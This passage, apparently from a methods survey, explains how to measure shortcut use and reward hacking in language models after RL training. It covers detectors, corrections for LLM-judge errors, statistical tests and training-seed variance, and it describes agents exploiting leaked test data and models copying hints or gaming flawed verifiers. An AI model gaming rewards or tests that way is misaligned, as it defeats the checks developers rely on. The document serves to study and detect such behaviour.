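Zhang and colleagues developed a detector that doesn't rely on the model admitting it took a shortcut. They interrupt the reasoning after each step, make the model answer immediately, and measure how strongly its probabilities concentrate on a few next tokens. A model working through a problem should become confident gradually, whereas one that has copied a hint may be confident from the start. The detector's score is the area under the curve of confidence across reasoning steps, so early confidence gives a high score.

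They report the detector's accuracy as AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen shortcut reply above a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would get 0.5. The ranges below cover three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters.

| Source of the shortcut | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Professor hint that gives the answer | 0.78–0.83 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Unannounced answer in the prompt, which the model learned to use in training | 0.86–0.94 | 0.69–0.77 |
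| Flawed verifier | 0.90–0.95 | 0.70–0.77 |

For comparison, they had GPT-4o read the chains of thought. On mathematics problems with the unannounced answer, GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.59 to 0.62, and the confidence detector's was 0.89 to 0.90. F1 combines the share of flagged replies that are shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that the detector flags.

An alternative measure of confidence, which tracked the probability of the correct answer, did not work for every shortcut. With Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, its AUROC was 0.947 for the unannounced answer but 0.100 for the flawed verifier, where the shortcut leads away from the correct answer.

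The detector was less reliable early in training, when the model had begun to use the shortcut but did not yet depend on it. This is a serious weakness when checking for suppression, since a model that has partly given up a shortcut may look much like one that has partly learned it. Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging mathematics problems. On easier ones, a model might settle on an answer early without using a shortcut, because it knows how to solve the problem, so the detector could raise more false alarms if training makes more problems easy for the model.

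### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A language model that looks for shortcuts in replies will miss some and wrongly flag some honest replies. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of shortcut replies that it flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of other replies that it flags. If s is the true shortcut rate, the measured rate m is

m = s·TPR + (1 − s)·FPR

Solving for s gives

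s = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Suppose the judge flags 14% of replies, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%. Then s = (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 12%. Of every 100 replies, the judge correctly flags 9.6 of the 12 shortcuts and wrongly flags 4.4 of the 88 others.

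False alarms make up a larger share of the flags as the shortcut becomes rarer. If the true rate fell from 12% to 1%, the same judge would still flag 5.75% of replies, and about six in seven of those flags would be wrong. The measured rate would fall by a bit more than half, although the true rate fell by more than 90%.

The formula requires a judge that does better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, so the judge's TPR must be higher than its FPR. The formula also requires good estimates of both rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the corrected rate is unbiased if the error rates are known, but in practice researchers estimate them from replies with known labels, usually assigned by people.

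A judge can have high accuracy and still miss most of the cases it is meant to find. Zaman and Srivastava labelled 100 replies by hand to check the judge that looked for acknowledged hints. It agreed with them on 80 replies, but it flagged only 31% of those that acknowledged the hint and wrongly flagged 11% of those that didn't. Given these figures, about 16 of the replies must have acknowledged the hint, so a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with them on about 84.

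Because the TPR and the FPR differ so little, an error of one point in m shifts the corrected rate by five points, compared with 1.3 points in the worked example. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that a flag rate near zero gives no information about the true rate if the judge's TPR is low. For example, if a judge has a TPR of 20% and never raises a false alarm, a measured rate of 2% means a true rate of 10%.

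The judge's error rates must also be accurate for the trained model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing error rates from one model for another assumes the judge errs at the same rates on both. Training can make a shortcut easier or harder to spot, so the geometry developer needs hand-labelled replies from her model from both before and after training.

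## When is a small difference more than sampling noise?

On the geometry developer's 200 conflict questions, the shortcut rate fell from 40% to 15%. A fall that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but many reported changes are much smaller. Suppose she trains a second model and tests it on 500 questions before and after training, scoring each reply for correctness and for whether it used the shortcut. Accuracy rises from 60% to 66%, and the shortcut rate falls from 12% to 9%. Another 500 questions, or a second set of replies to the same ones, would have given somewhat different figures. This variation, called *sampling noise*, could account for some or all of either change.

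### Standard errors and intervals

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The developer wants to know the rate over the whole pool. The *standard error* (SE) measures how far a rate p, measured on n questions, typically lies from it:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a shortcut rate of 12% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 500), or 1.45 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured rate, from 9.2% to 14.8%. If researchers repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

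To get the standard error of a difference between two rates, she squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root.

| | Before | After | Change | SE of the change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 66% | up 6 points | 3.0 | 0.03 to 12.0 |
| Shortcut rate | 12% | 9% | down 3 points | 1.9 | −0.8 to 6.8 |

The interval for the change in accuracy excludes zero, but it would have included zero if the trained model had answered one fewer question correctly. The interval for the change in the shortcut rate includes zero, so the 3-point fall could easily be noise.

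The interval for the change in the shortcut rate runs from a rise of 0.8 points to a fall of 6.8, which would remove more than half of the original 12%. The data are compatible with no suppression and with a lot of it, so the researcher can report that training improved accuracy, but not that it left the shortcut alone. The accuracy result doesn't settle the question, because accuracy can rise by 6 points whether the shortcut rate rises or falls. Even an interval that excluded zero would rule out only noise. The measured rate could still have fallen because the model had fewer opportunities to take the shortcut, or because some shortcuts went undetected.

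### Asking the same questions before and after

The calculation above treats the two tests as if they used different questions. The developer used the same 500 both times, so she can compare the replies question by question:

| | Shortcut after | No shortcut after |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut before | 20 | 40 |
| No shortcut before | 25 | 415 |

Only the 65 questions on which the behaviour changed carry information about the difference. If training had no effect, they should split about evenly. *McNemar's test* measures how uneven the split is:

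z = (40 − 25) / √(40 + 25) = 1.86

The result just misses the usual threshold of 1.96. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact version of the test to compare how robots behave under different instructions. The exact test gives the *p-value*, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if there were no real effect. For 40 against 25, the p-value is about 8%.

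The paired interval for the fall is about −0.2 to 6.2 points. It is narrower than the unpaired one because the same questions tend to produce shortcuts in both tests. Shortcuts appeared in both tests on 20 questions, compared with about 5 expected if the two sets of shortcuts were unrelated. This overlap reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by 31%, which is equivalent to having about 725 questions in the unpaired comparison.

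Miller calls this a free gain in precision and recommends it wherever two models answer the same questions. But a reader can't do the calculation from the two rates alone, and needs the developer to publish the four counts, or at least the 40 and the 25.

### How many questions would be enough?

Before running a test, the developer can work out how likely it is to detect a change of a given size. This probability is the test's *power*, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For two rates p₁ and p₂ measured on different questions, the number needed in each test is

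n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. To detect a fall from 12% to 9%, she needs about 1,635 questions before training and the same number after. If she asks the same questions both times and the overlap is similar to that in her data, she needs only about 1,130.

With 500 questions, the unpaired comparison would detect a true fall of 3 points only about a third of the time, and the paired one a little under half the time. So she should have expected to miss the threshold even if the fall was real. As the shortcut becomes rarer and the changes smaller, detecting them takes more questions. A fall from 4% to 3% would take about 5,300 questions per test.

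Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. In the unpaired comparison, a starting rate of 12% would have to fall by about 3.8 points to count as significant. If the true fall is 3 points, every significant result overstates it by at least a quarter.

In Miller's example, two models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. He calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions. This is too high because he takes the variance of the differences to be 1/9, when his assumptions give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. The correct figure is about 727 questions. His advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions is still reasonable, because his example leaves out the randomness of sampled replies, which raises the number needed.

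### Questions that come in groups

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. But the developer's 500 questions might consist of five questions about each of 100 diagrams. A model that misreads a diagram may get several of the questions about it wrong, so the fifth question about a diagram adds less information than the first.

When each group has m questions and the results within a group have a correlation of r, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With five questions per diagram and a correlation of 0.25, the variance doubles, so the 500 questions give only as much precision as 250 independent ones. If the variance doubled for both accuracy tests in the first table, the interval for the gain would widen to about −2.4 to 14.4 points and would no longer exclude zero.

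Miller computed the correction for three real tests. DROP asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, and accounting for this grouping raised its standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. DROP was therefore about as precise as a test with 1,030 independent questions. MGSM translates each of 250 mathematics problems into several languages, and its standard error nearly doubled. For RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10%. The correction depends on how similar the results within each group are, so the developer has to estimate it from her own data.

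One method, the *cluster bootstrap*, is to draw whole groups at random from the data, with replacement, recalculate the rate, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies. Jang and colleagues first draw tasks and then starting positions within each task, because a robot tends to behave similarly from different starting positions in the same task.

Grouping is especially likely in shortcut tests, because testers often insert the same cue into hundreds of questions. The interval then applies only to how the model responds to that cue on other questions. The model's response to other cues may be very different, as it was across Zaman and Srivastava's three hints.

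### Several replies to each question

A model may take the shortcut on one attempt at a question and not on the next. The developer can reduce this part of the noise by sampling K replies per question and averaging them. The variance of the overall rate is then

(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

In another example from Miller, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Sampling two replies per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. No number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

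Ten replies to each of 500 questions therefore give less information than one reply to each of 5,000 questions. Under the same assumption, the true standard error with ten replies is 1.4 points, but treating the 5,000 replies as independent would give 0.7. The correct method is to average the replies to each question, then compute the standard error across the 500 averages.

Sampling more replies per question helps most when the developer compares the same questions before and after training, because this pairing already removes much of the variation between questions. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one reply per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can detect with 80% power from about 13 points to 7 or 8.

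She could also remove the randomness by making the model always choose its most likely next token, as Zaman and Srivastava did in their hint experiments. Miller advises against this when the aim is only to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour under study. Suppose the model answers with a single token, and on every question it follows the wording 60% of the time before training and 40% after. If it always chose the most likely token, the measured shortcut rate would fall from 100% to 0%, so a drop of 20 percentage points would look like complete suppression.

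### Small tests

The intervals so far rely on the *central limit theorem* (CLT), which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. This approximation fails when there are few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and known true accuracies. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the usual interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

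They recommend the *Wilson interval* or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. If the developer finds 3 shortcuts in 30 questions, the usual interval is −0.7% to 20.7%, which includes impossible negative values, while the Wilson interval is 3.5% to 25.6%. Of the methods they simulated on small tests with grouped questions, including Miller's corrected standard error, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should.

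Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Miller applies the central limit theorem to tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for tests with thousands. They object that many current tests are much smaller, and that a large test often consists of small sub-tests that should be analyzed separately.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on two mathematics competitions, AIME'24 (30 problems) and AMC'23 (40 problems), changing only the random seed used to sample replies. One more right answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points on AIME'24 and 2.5 on AMC'23.

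They describe the standard deviation across seeds as 5 to 15 points, but no standard deviation in their main table exceeds 9. The table is more plausible because, if the replies are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy on 30 problems can't exceed √(0.25 / 30), or 9.1 points. The figure of 15 may be the gap between the best and worst runs. Either way, a single run can't establish a gain of a few points, and they recommend at least ten runs.

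Under this standard, several gains from reinforcement learning disappeared. The Open-RS models were reported to improve by 10–15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement over the model they were trained from. On AIME'24, Open-RS2 averaged 31.3% and the starting model 28.7%, a gap smaller than its standard error of about 2.9 points. DeepScaleR, trained from the same model, reached 37.0%.

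Running the same 30 problems ten times does not reduce the noise from the choice of problems. The next year's competition, AIME'25, is a better check on that noise, and DeepScaleR again led the starting model on it by about 8 points. Reinforcement learning on models without earlier reasoning training also produced gains far beyond the noise. For example, Oat-Zero scored 73.5% on MATH500, compared with 51.7% for its base model.

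The computer used for testing can also affect the score. The same model's score on AIME'24 varied by up to 8% between computing clusters, even after averaging over seeds, so the developer should run both tests on the same machine with the same settings. Each of these checks concerns only one trained model, and a second training run would add more variation.

### A detectable fall can still be small

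With enough data, even a small fall can exceed the noise, which makes it more likely that someone will mistake it for suppression. If 20,000 questions showed a fall in shortcut use from 12.0% to 11.3%, the confidence interval for the change would exclude zero, but the model would still take the shortcut almost as often as before.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case, although it tests a change in the prompt and involves no training. Seven AI agents worked on prediction tasks with planted shortcuts that raise the score on a public test but fail on hidden data. In one task, the same users or devices appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up much of the answer instead of predicting it. In half of the runs, the prompt also included an instruction not to rely on leaked data or similar flaws.

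The instruction reduced reward hacking from 60.2% to 54.0% of runs. The 95% interval for this 6.2-point fall is 2.95 to 9.54 points, so it is very unlikely to be sampling noise. But even a 9.54-point fall would leave reward hacking in about 51% of runs.

In 552 pairs of runs, the two runs differed only in whether the prompt included the extra instruction, and the judging models agreed on both. The agent hacked in both runs in 282 pairs, only without the instruction in 55, and only with it in 27. McNemar's z is 28 / √82 = 3.1, above the 5% significance threshold of 1.96, so the difference is unlikely to be sampling noise alone. But it is small. Of the 337 pairs in which the agent hacked without the instruction, it also hacked with the instruction in 84%.

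Agents also differed widely around the average change of 6.2 points. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3 points.

### Choosing among many results

Prasad and colleagues report a separate test for each agent. The more tests someone runs, the more likely at least one crosses the 5% threshold by luck. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, that chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The *Bonferroni correction*, a simple remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for seven agents the p-value has to be below about 0.7%.

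| Agent | Fall in reward hacking | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.4 points | 15.6 to 33.3 | below 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.9 | 2.8 to 15.0 | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8 | 0.0 to 16.1 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6 | 0.6 to 10.6 | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.0 | −2.2 to 12.2 | 26.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.0 | −5.7 to 5.7 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −8.3 | −17.2 to 0.6 | 9.9% |

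Sonnet's fall would be significant on its own but is not after the correction, so only GPT-5.4's change remains significant. Whether a borderline result counts as significant can also depend on the method. In the Opus row, the interval excludes zero but the p-value is above 5%, because the two figures come from different methods.

Choosing the best of several checkpoints (versions saved during training) causes the same problem less visibly. Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints, all with a true shortcut rate of 12%, and tests each on its own 500 questions. The lowest measured rate will be about 9.8% on average. If she reports that checkpoint, she will seem to have reduced shortcut use by 2.2 points when nothing has changed. The bias is smaller if all ten answer the same questions, because they then share some of the noise. She can avoid it by choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions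 and measuring its shortcut rate on another.

A researcher should also decide before training which measure counts. Chaudhry (2026) did this in *Is It RL or Data?*, which compares GRPO with a simpler method that samples replies, keeps the correct ones and trains on those. Chaudhry fixed the main comparisons, the predictions and the criterion for success before any training run, and used one set of problems only to choose settings. The paper labels the comparisons that were added after the test results were known.

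One prediction was that the simpler method would make up most of its deficit if it trained only on problems that the starting model sometimes solves. Instead, its accuracy fell by 2.7 points, with an interval from −5.2 to 0.0. Chaudhry concludes that this choice of problems does not help, but does not claim that it hurts, partly because running the same test on a different machine had moved scores by up to 2.3 points. The geometry developer should be equally cautious about her 3-point drop.

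### How to show that little has changed

Suppose she wants to claim that training left the shortcut rate essentially unchanged. Before seeing the data, she has to choose an *equivalence margin*, the largest change she would regard as unimportant. Then she checks whether the whole interval lies within that margin. By convention, she uses a 90% interval, which gives a 5% risk of error on each side. With a margin of 2 points either way, her paired result does not support the claim, because its 90% interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points.

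Showing that two rates are nearly equal usually takes more data than showing that they differ. If the true rate were 12% both before and after training, a researcher would need about 4,500 questions in each of two unpaired tests to have an 80% chance of showing that the change was under 2 percentage points.

Showing that an effect falls within a margin is more informative when the margin is small. Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the software through which an agent runs affects its reward hacking. They found a 99.1% probability that the effect on GPT-5.4 was smaller than 15 points in either direction, and a 99.8% probability for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But 15 points is more than twice the average effect of their extra instruction, so the software could still have an effect large enough to matter to a developer.

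The developer can also set a margin for suppression. She might decide in advance that suppression means at least halving the shortcut rate, a fall of 6 points from 12%. Her paired interval of −0.2 to 6.2 contains both 0 and 6, so the result is inconclusive. In BAITBENCH, halving the rate would have required a fall of about 30 points, but the interval ends at 9.54. By that standard, the data are good evidence that the instruction did not suppress reward hacking.

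### When the count is zero

Suppose another model takes no shortcuts on 100 questions after training. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which can't be right because 100 questions can't rule out a low rate of shortcuts. The developer can instead find the highest true rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing none. If the true rate is p and the questions are independent, that chance is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. It equals 5% when p is about 2.95%, so a count of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%.

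If a model takes no shortcuts in n questions, the 95% upper limit on its shortcut rate is roughly 3/n. To claim a rate below 1%, a researcher needs about 300 questions with no shortcuts. The Wilson interval is somewhat more cautious because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Jang and colleagues gave a robot instructions it could not carry out, such as eating the cream cheese, and counted how often it stayed still. It never stayed still in 200 episodes, and they report the rate as 0 to 1.9%.

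A count of zero in a very small test is almost no evidence that the true rate is low. In a pilot for BAITBENCH, an agent cheated in 2 of 3 runs, and in 0 of 3 when the prompt included an instruction to keep a log of its experiments. By the same calculation, 0 of 3 is compatible with a true rate of 63%. In the main study, every prompt included an instruction to keep a log, and most runs still involved reward hacking.

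The limit of 3/n also holds only if the detector catches every shortcut. If a judge that catches 31% of shortcuts, like Zaman and Srivastava's, flagged none of 100 replies, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

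## Would a second training run give the same result?

Suppose the geometry developer tests her second model on 50,000 questions and confirms that its shortcut rate fell from 12% to 9%, with a margin of error under half a percentage point. This is good evidence about that model, and it may be enough for deciding whether to release it. It is weaker evidence that her training method reduces shortcut use, because she has tried the method only once.

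A second run with the same data and settings would produce a different model, because training depends on random choices, such as the order of the questions, the replies the model samples and the starting values of any new weights. A number called the training *seed* sets these choices, and *training-run variance* is the variation between models trained by the same recipe with different seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied only the seeds used to sample answers from finished models, so their 20 runs per model don't measure this variance.

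### Three sources of variation

| What varies | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|
| Which questions the test contains | More questions, or the same questions for every model |
| Which replies the model samples | More replies per question |
| Which model the seed produces | More training runs |

If the developer trains R models and tests each on the same n questions with K replies per question, the variance of their average score is roughly

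variance between runs / R + variance between questions / n + variance within a question / (R × n × K)

Another term, which accounts for questions that suit one run better than another, shrinks as R × n grows. Adding questions or replies does not change the first term.

Suppose accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, and one model answers 500 questions once each and gets 60% right. Sampling noise adds a standard error of 2.2 points, so the total standard error is √(5² + 2.2²) = 5.5 points. Testing that model on 5,000 questions would reduce the total only to 5.0, while training five models and testing each on the original 500 questions would reduce it to about 3.1.

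### A gain that came from one seed

Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model that operates simple web pages by clicking and typing. They started from a model already trained to imitate examples (supervised fine-tuning), then applied GRPO with many different settings. In 275 test episodes, the starting model succeeded 44.7% of the time and the best GRPO model did 5.1 percentage points better. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.001, but the episodes came from only 11 tasks, and the confidence interval for the improvement reached zero after accounting for that grouping.

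Gan and colleagues then repeated the best-scoring recipe with six training seeds and tested each model on 55 episodes, on which the starting model had succeeded 49.1% of the time. The six models scored 49.1%, 52.7%, 45.5%, 49.1%, 50.9% and 50.9%, an average of 49.7%. The highest score came from the same seed number as the run that had first appeared to win, and the other five averaged 49.1%, the same as the starting model. They conclude that the gain was noise from the choice of training seed.

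However, the 5.1 points and the six-seed average come from different tests. On the 55 episodes, the winning seed was ahead by only 3.6 points (two episodes), so the lead on that test shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.6 when averaged over six seeds. The spread between seeds may also be partly due to which questions were on the test, since equally capable models can easily differ by an episode or two out of 55. Whether the spread comes from training or from the questions, the original run was poor evidence that the recipe works.

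Their 95% interval for the average, 47.7% to 51.7%, is slightly too narrow because it uses a multiplier of 1.96, which suits large samples. With six runs the multiplier should be 2.57, which gives 47.1% to 52.3%. The wider interval still rules out an average gain of more than about 3 points on these episodes.

### How much do training runs vary?

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found much more variation when they trained a model with about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions. They report a sampling error of ±3.4 points and describe training variation as roughly twice as large, apparently because the best and worst runs were 7.7 points apart. A like-for-like comparison would use the standard deviation between runs, which was 4.4 points, and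 the standard error from sampling. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, that standard error is about 1.7 points and the ratio is about 2.5.

All three runs were supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how much the results of reinforcement learning vary. Kirouane and Petrocheilos later applied GRPO to a related model that scored 73.7%, training it once with each of four rewards. The three rewards that included correctness raised the score to 77.2%, 77.2% and 77.0%, and a random reward raised it to 74.0%. They decline to claim the gain of about 3.5 points because it is smaller than 7.7. This may be too cautious, because the 7.7 comes from a different stage of training and the three models finished within 0.2 points of one another. But all four runs used the same seed and data order, so they don't show how the results would change with a new seed.

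Apparent differences between training runs can also be mostly sampling noise. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small model on 1,023 mathematics problems with five seeds. They labelled a problem as hard if a model solved it on at most 10% of attempts, then compared the lists of hard problems from different seeds, two at a time. Of the problems on either list, 24.9% were on only one. When they tested a single model twice, with 32 new replies per problem each time, the figure was 20.2%, or about 81% of the disagreement between seeds. With 128 replies per problem, the figures fell to 16.6% between seeds and 12.3% for the retested model, although the 16.6% comes from a single pair of seeds.

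Accuracy may also vary little between runs of reinforcement learning on code. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained 32-billion-parameter models to solve programming problems, using six rewards that differed in the size of their test inputs. Rewards based only on small inputs produced more programs that were too slow for large ones, and stricter rewards produced more wrong answers. This trade-off persisted across seeds, and late in training the six models solved nearly the same share of hard problems. If that share varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the gap between the highest and lowest of six runs would typically be about 13 points. The evidence is indirect because the rewards also differed, and their effects could have offset differences between runs.

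These results differ partly because the studies measured different things. A problem that a model solves exactly 10% of the time will get the label "hard" in about 60% of tests with 32 replies, so two tests of the same model will disagree about it 48% of the time. Most of these errors cancel out in an average over 1,000 problems, but they all count when comparing lists. Zheng and colleagues reduced sampling noise further by using 5 or 10 replies per problem and averaging the last four checkpoints.

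Runs probably also differ more when training changes the model more. In the web-agent runs with six seeds, the updates were so small that the model almost always preferred the same next token as before, which left the runs little room to diverge. On ten other tasks, where the starting model succeeded 20% of the time, Gan and colleagues tried a learning rate (the size of each update) about three times as large. Success fell to 14% with one seed and rose to 38% with another. The Greek training also changed its model a lot, since it taught the model to reason in a language it had never reasoned in. A developer therefore can't assume that the variance between training runs in someone else's experiment applies to hers.

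### How many runs are enough?

To compare two training methods, the number of runs needed for each is

n = 2 × (z_α/2 + z_β)² × σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs and Δ is the true difference the researcher wants to detect. The values of z_α/2 and z_β are 1.96 and 0.84, as in the calculation for questions. If σ is 5 points and Δ is 2 points, n = 2 × 2.8² × 25 / 4 = 98 runs per method. For 90% power, z_β is 1.28 and the number rises to about 131.

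Because σ and Δ are both squared, doubling the difference or halving the variation cuts the number of runs needed to a quarter. With σ still at 5 points, detecting a 4-point difference takes about 25 runs per method, and detecting an 8-point difference takes about 7. With σ at 2.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 25 runs per method. When the formula gives only a few runs, the number needed is somewhat higher, because so few runs give a poor estimate of σ.

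The factor of 2 is there because both methods vary from run to run. If the geometry developer only wants to know whether her method changes the model she started from, she has to repeat only the training, because the starting model is fixed. She then needs 49 runs instead of 98, provided her test has enough questions to measure the starting model accurately.

Few developers could afford the larger figure. One of the 32-billion-parameter runs by Zheng and colleagues used 256 processors for about 44 hours, or roughly 11,000 processor-hours, so 98 runs for each of two methods would take about 2.2 million. Estimating σ precisely would also take many runs. From their three runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval for σ of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 21 runs per method at the low end of that interval and about 3,000 at the high end.

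Larger differences take fewer runs to detect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also compared training only on examples with written reasoning to training that added a second phase with ordinary conversations. The six models trained the first way averaged 73.6%, and the nine trained the second way averaged 66.7%. With a σ of 4.4 points, the formula gives about 7 runs per method to detect a 6.9-point difference, so 15 runs were about enough. If the two methods were equivalent, shuffling the labels among the 15 models would produce a gap this large about 0.08% of the time. However, the two groups used different mixtures of training-data versions, and when labels were shuffled only within each version, the p-value rose to 12.5%. That stricter test allowed only 16 arrangements, so it had little chance of reaching significance.

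### When some runs find the shortcut and others don't

The shortcut rate can vary between runs much more than accuracy does, because GRPO can reinforce a shortcut only after the model has tried it. Suppose a flaw in the verifier lets a shortcut earn full reward, and the untrained model uses it in one reply out of 20,000. A training run that samples 16,000 replies has about a 55% chance of including the shortcut at least once. If a reply that uses it earns more than the other replies to the same question, training makes the model use the shortcut more often, which earns more reward and reinforces it further. Two runs of the same recipe could therefore end up with very different shortcut rates because one sampled the shortcut early by chance.

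Suppose four of ten runs end with a shortcut rate of 90% and the other six with a rate of zero. The mean is 36%, but no run is close to it, and the standard deviation between runs is about 46 points. If the shortcut earns a correct score 75% of the time and the intended route 70%, accuracy is 74.5% in the first group and 70% in the second, so a 90-point difference in shortcut use changes accuracy by only 4.5 points.

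The three Greek runs show a similar pattern in a behaviour that is not a shortcut. The models left out the answer line that the prompt asked for on 10%, 41% and 3% of questions. These rates span 38 points, compared with 7.7 for accuracy, and their mean of 18% isn't close to any of them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect an occasional failure that affects roughly one run in three, though three runs are far too few to establish that frequency. Other behaviours hardly varied. All three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. So a developer can't know whether a shortcut rate will vary more or less than accuracy until she has measured it in several runs.

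If the runs split into two groups, she should report the share of runs that adopted the shortcut and the shortcut rate within each group. She should decide beforehand what counts as adoption, such as a rate above 50%. She should also report a confidence interval for the share, counting each training run as one observation no matter how many questions the model answered. For 4 runs out of 10, the Wilson interval is 17% to 69%. Showing that a new method had reduced the share from 40% to 20% would take about 80 runs of each method.

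A few clean runs are therefore weak evidence that a method prevents a shortcut. If none of five runs produces the shortcut, the true share of runs that would produce it could still be as high as 45%, by the same calculation as for a count of zero shortcuts. After a single clean run, the upper limit is 95%.

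## What happens to image use, hint following and tool use as accuracy rises?

Several groups have trained models with a reliable answer key and separately measured how the models reached their answers. Accuracy on the training task rose in each case, but the models' methods changed in different ways. Some models copied hints or ran needless searches more often. In one study, a model came to depend more on images but got no better at finding things in them.

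### Physics problems with every training image blacked out

SeePhys Pro, the benchmark by Xiang and colleagues, contains 1,000 physics problems, each in four versions with the same answer. Level 1 is text alone. Level 2 moves the physical layout, such as the wiring of a circuit, into a diagram. Level 3 adds the labels and quantities to the diagram, and Level 4 is a single image that includes the handwritten question.

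They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with a close relative of GRPO on about 8,000 other physics problems that GPT-5-mini had selected as requiring the image. They then repeated the training with every image replaced by a black one and all other settings unchanged. They tested both models with the images intact.

| | Text only (Level 1) | Single image (Level 4) | Gap in points | Level 4 ÷ Level 1 |
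|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 6.4% | 3.5 | 0.65 |
| Trained with images | 18.3% | 10.8% | 7.5 | 0.59 |
| Trained with black images | 20.9% | 13.0% | 7.9 | 0.62 |

The model trained on black images scored higher on both versions, but this lead may be noise. The main test set has 800 problems per level, so the leads of 2.6 and 2.2 points have standard errors of about 2.0 and 1.6. A second training run could also change the order. The table does show a large gain without any usable training images.

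Xiang and colleagues cite the wider gap between accuracy on the text and image versions as evidence that training did not improve the use of images. But much of that widening would have occurred even if accuracy on both versions had risen by the same factor. Training with images multiplied accuracy on the text version by 1.85. The same increase on the image version would have widened the gap from 3.5 to 6.5 points, accounting for 3.0 of the 4.0 points by which it grew. For the model trained on black images, the same calculation accounts for 3.9 of the 4.4 points.

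The ratio in the last column removes this effect, and it hardly changed. It is also imprecise, because the untrained model would have solved only about 51 of the image versions of 800 problems. Treating the two levels as separate samples, the first ratio has a 95% interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.91. So these results can't show that the model became worse at using images relative to text. There is no sign that it became better either, although its accuracy on the image version rose by more than two thirds.

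They also don't show that the trained models ignore images. Accuracy rose even on the Level 1 problems, which have no images. Xiang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to better physics (choosing the right law, handling equations and calculating), familiarity with common problem types, and more reliable answers. Much of that is legitimate work that doesn't need an image.

### What the model learned from the text

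A model can learn from problems it can't solve because some guesses earn reward, and a collection of problems can have regularities, such as typical answer ranges, that no single problem reveals. To find out where the gains came from, Xiang and colleagues also deleted part of the training text while keeping the images black.

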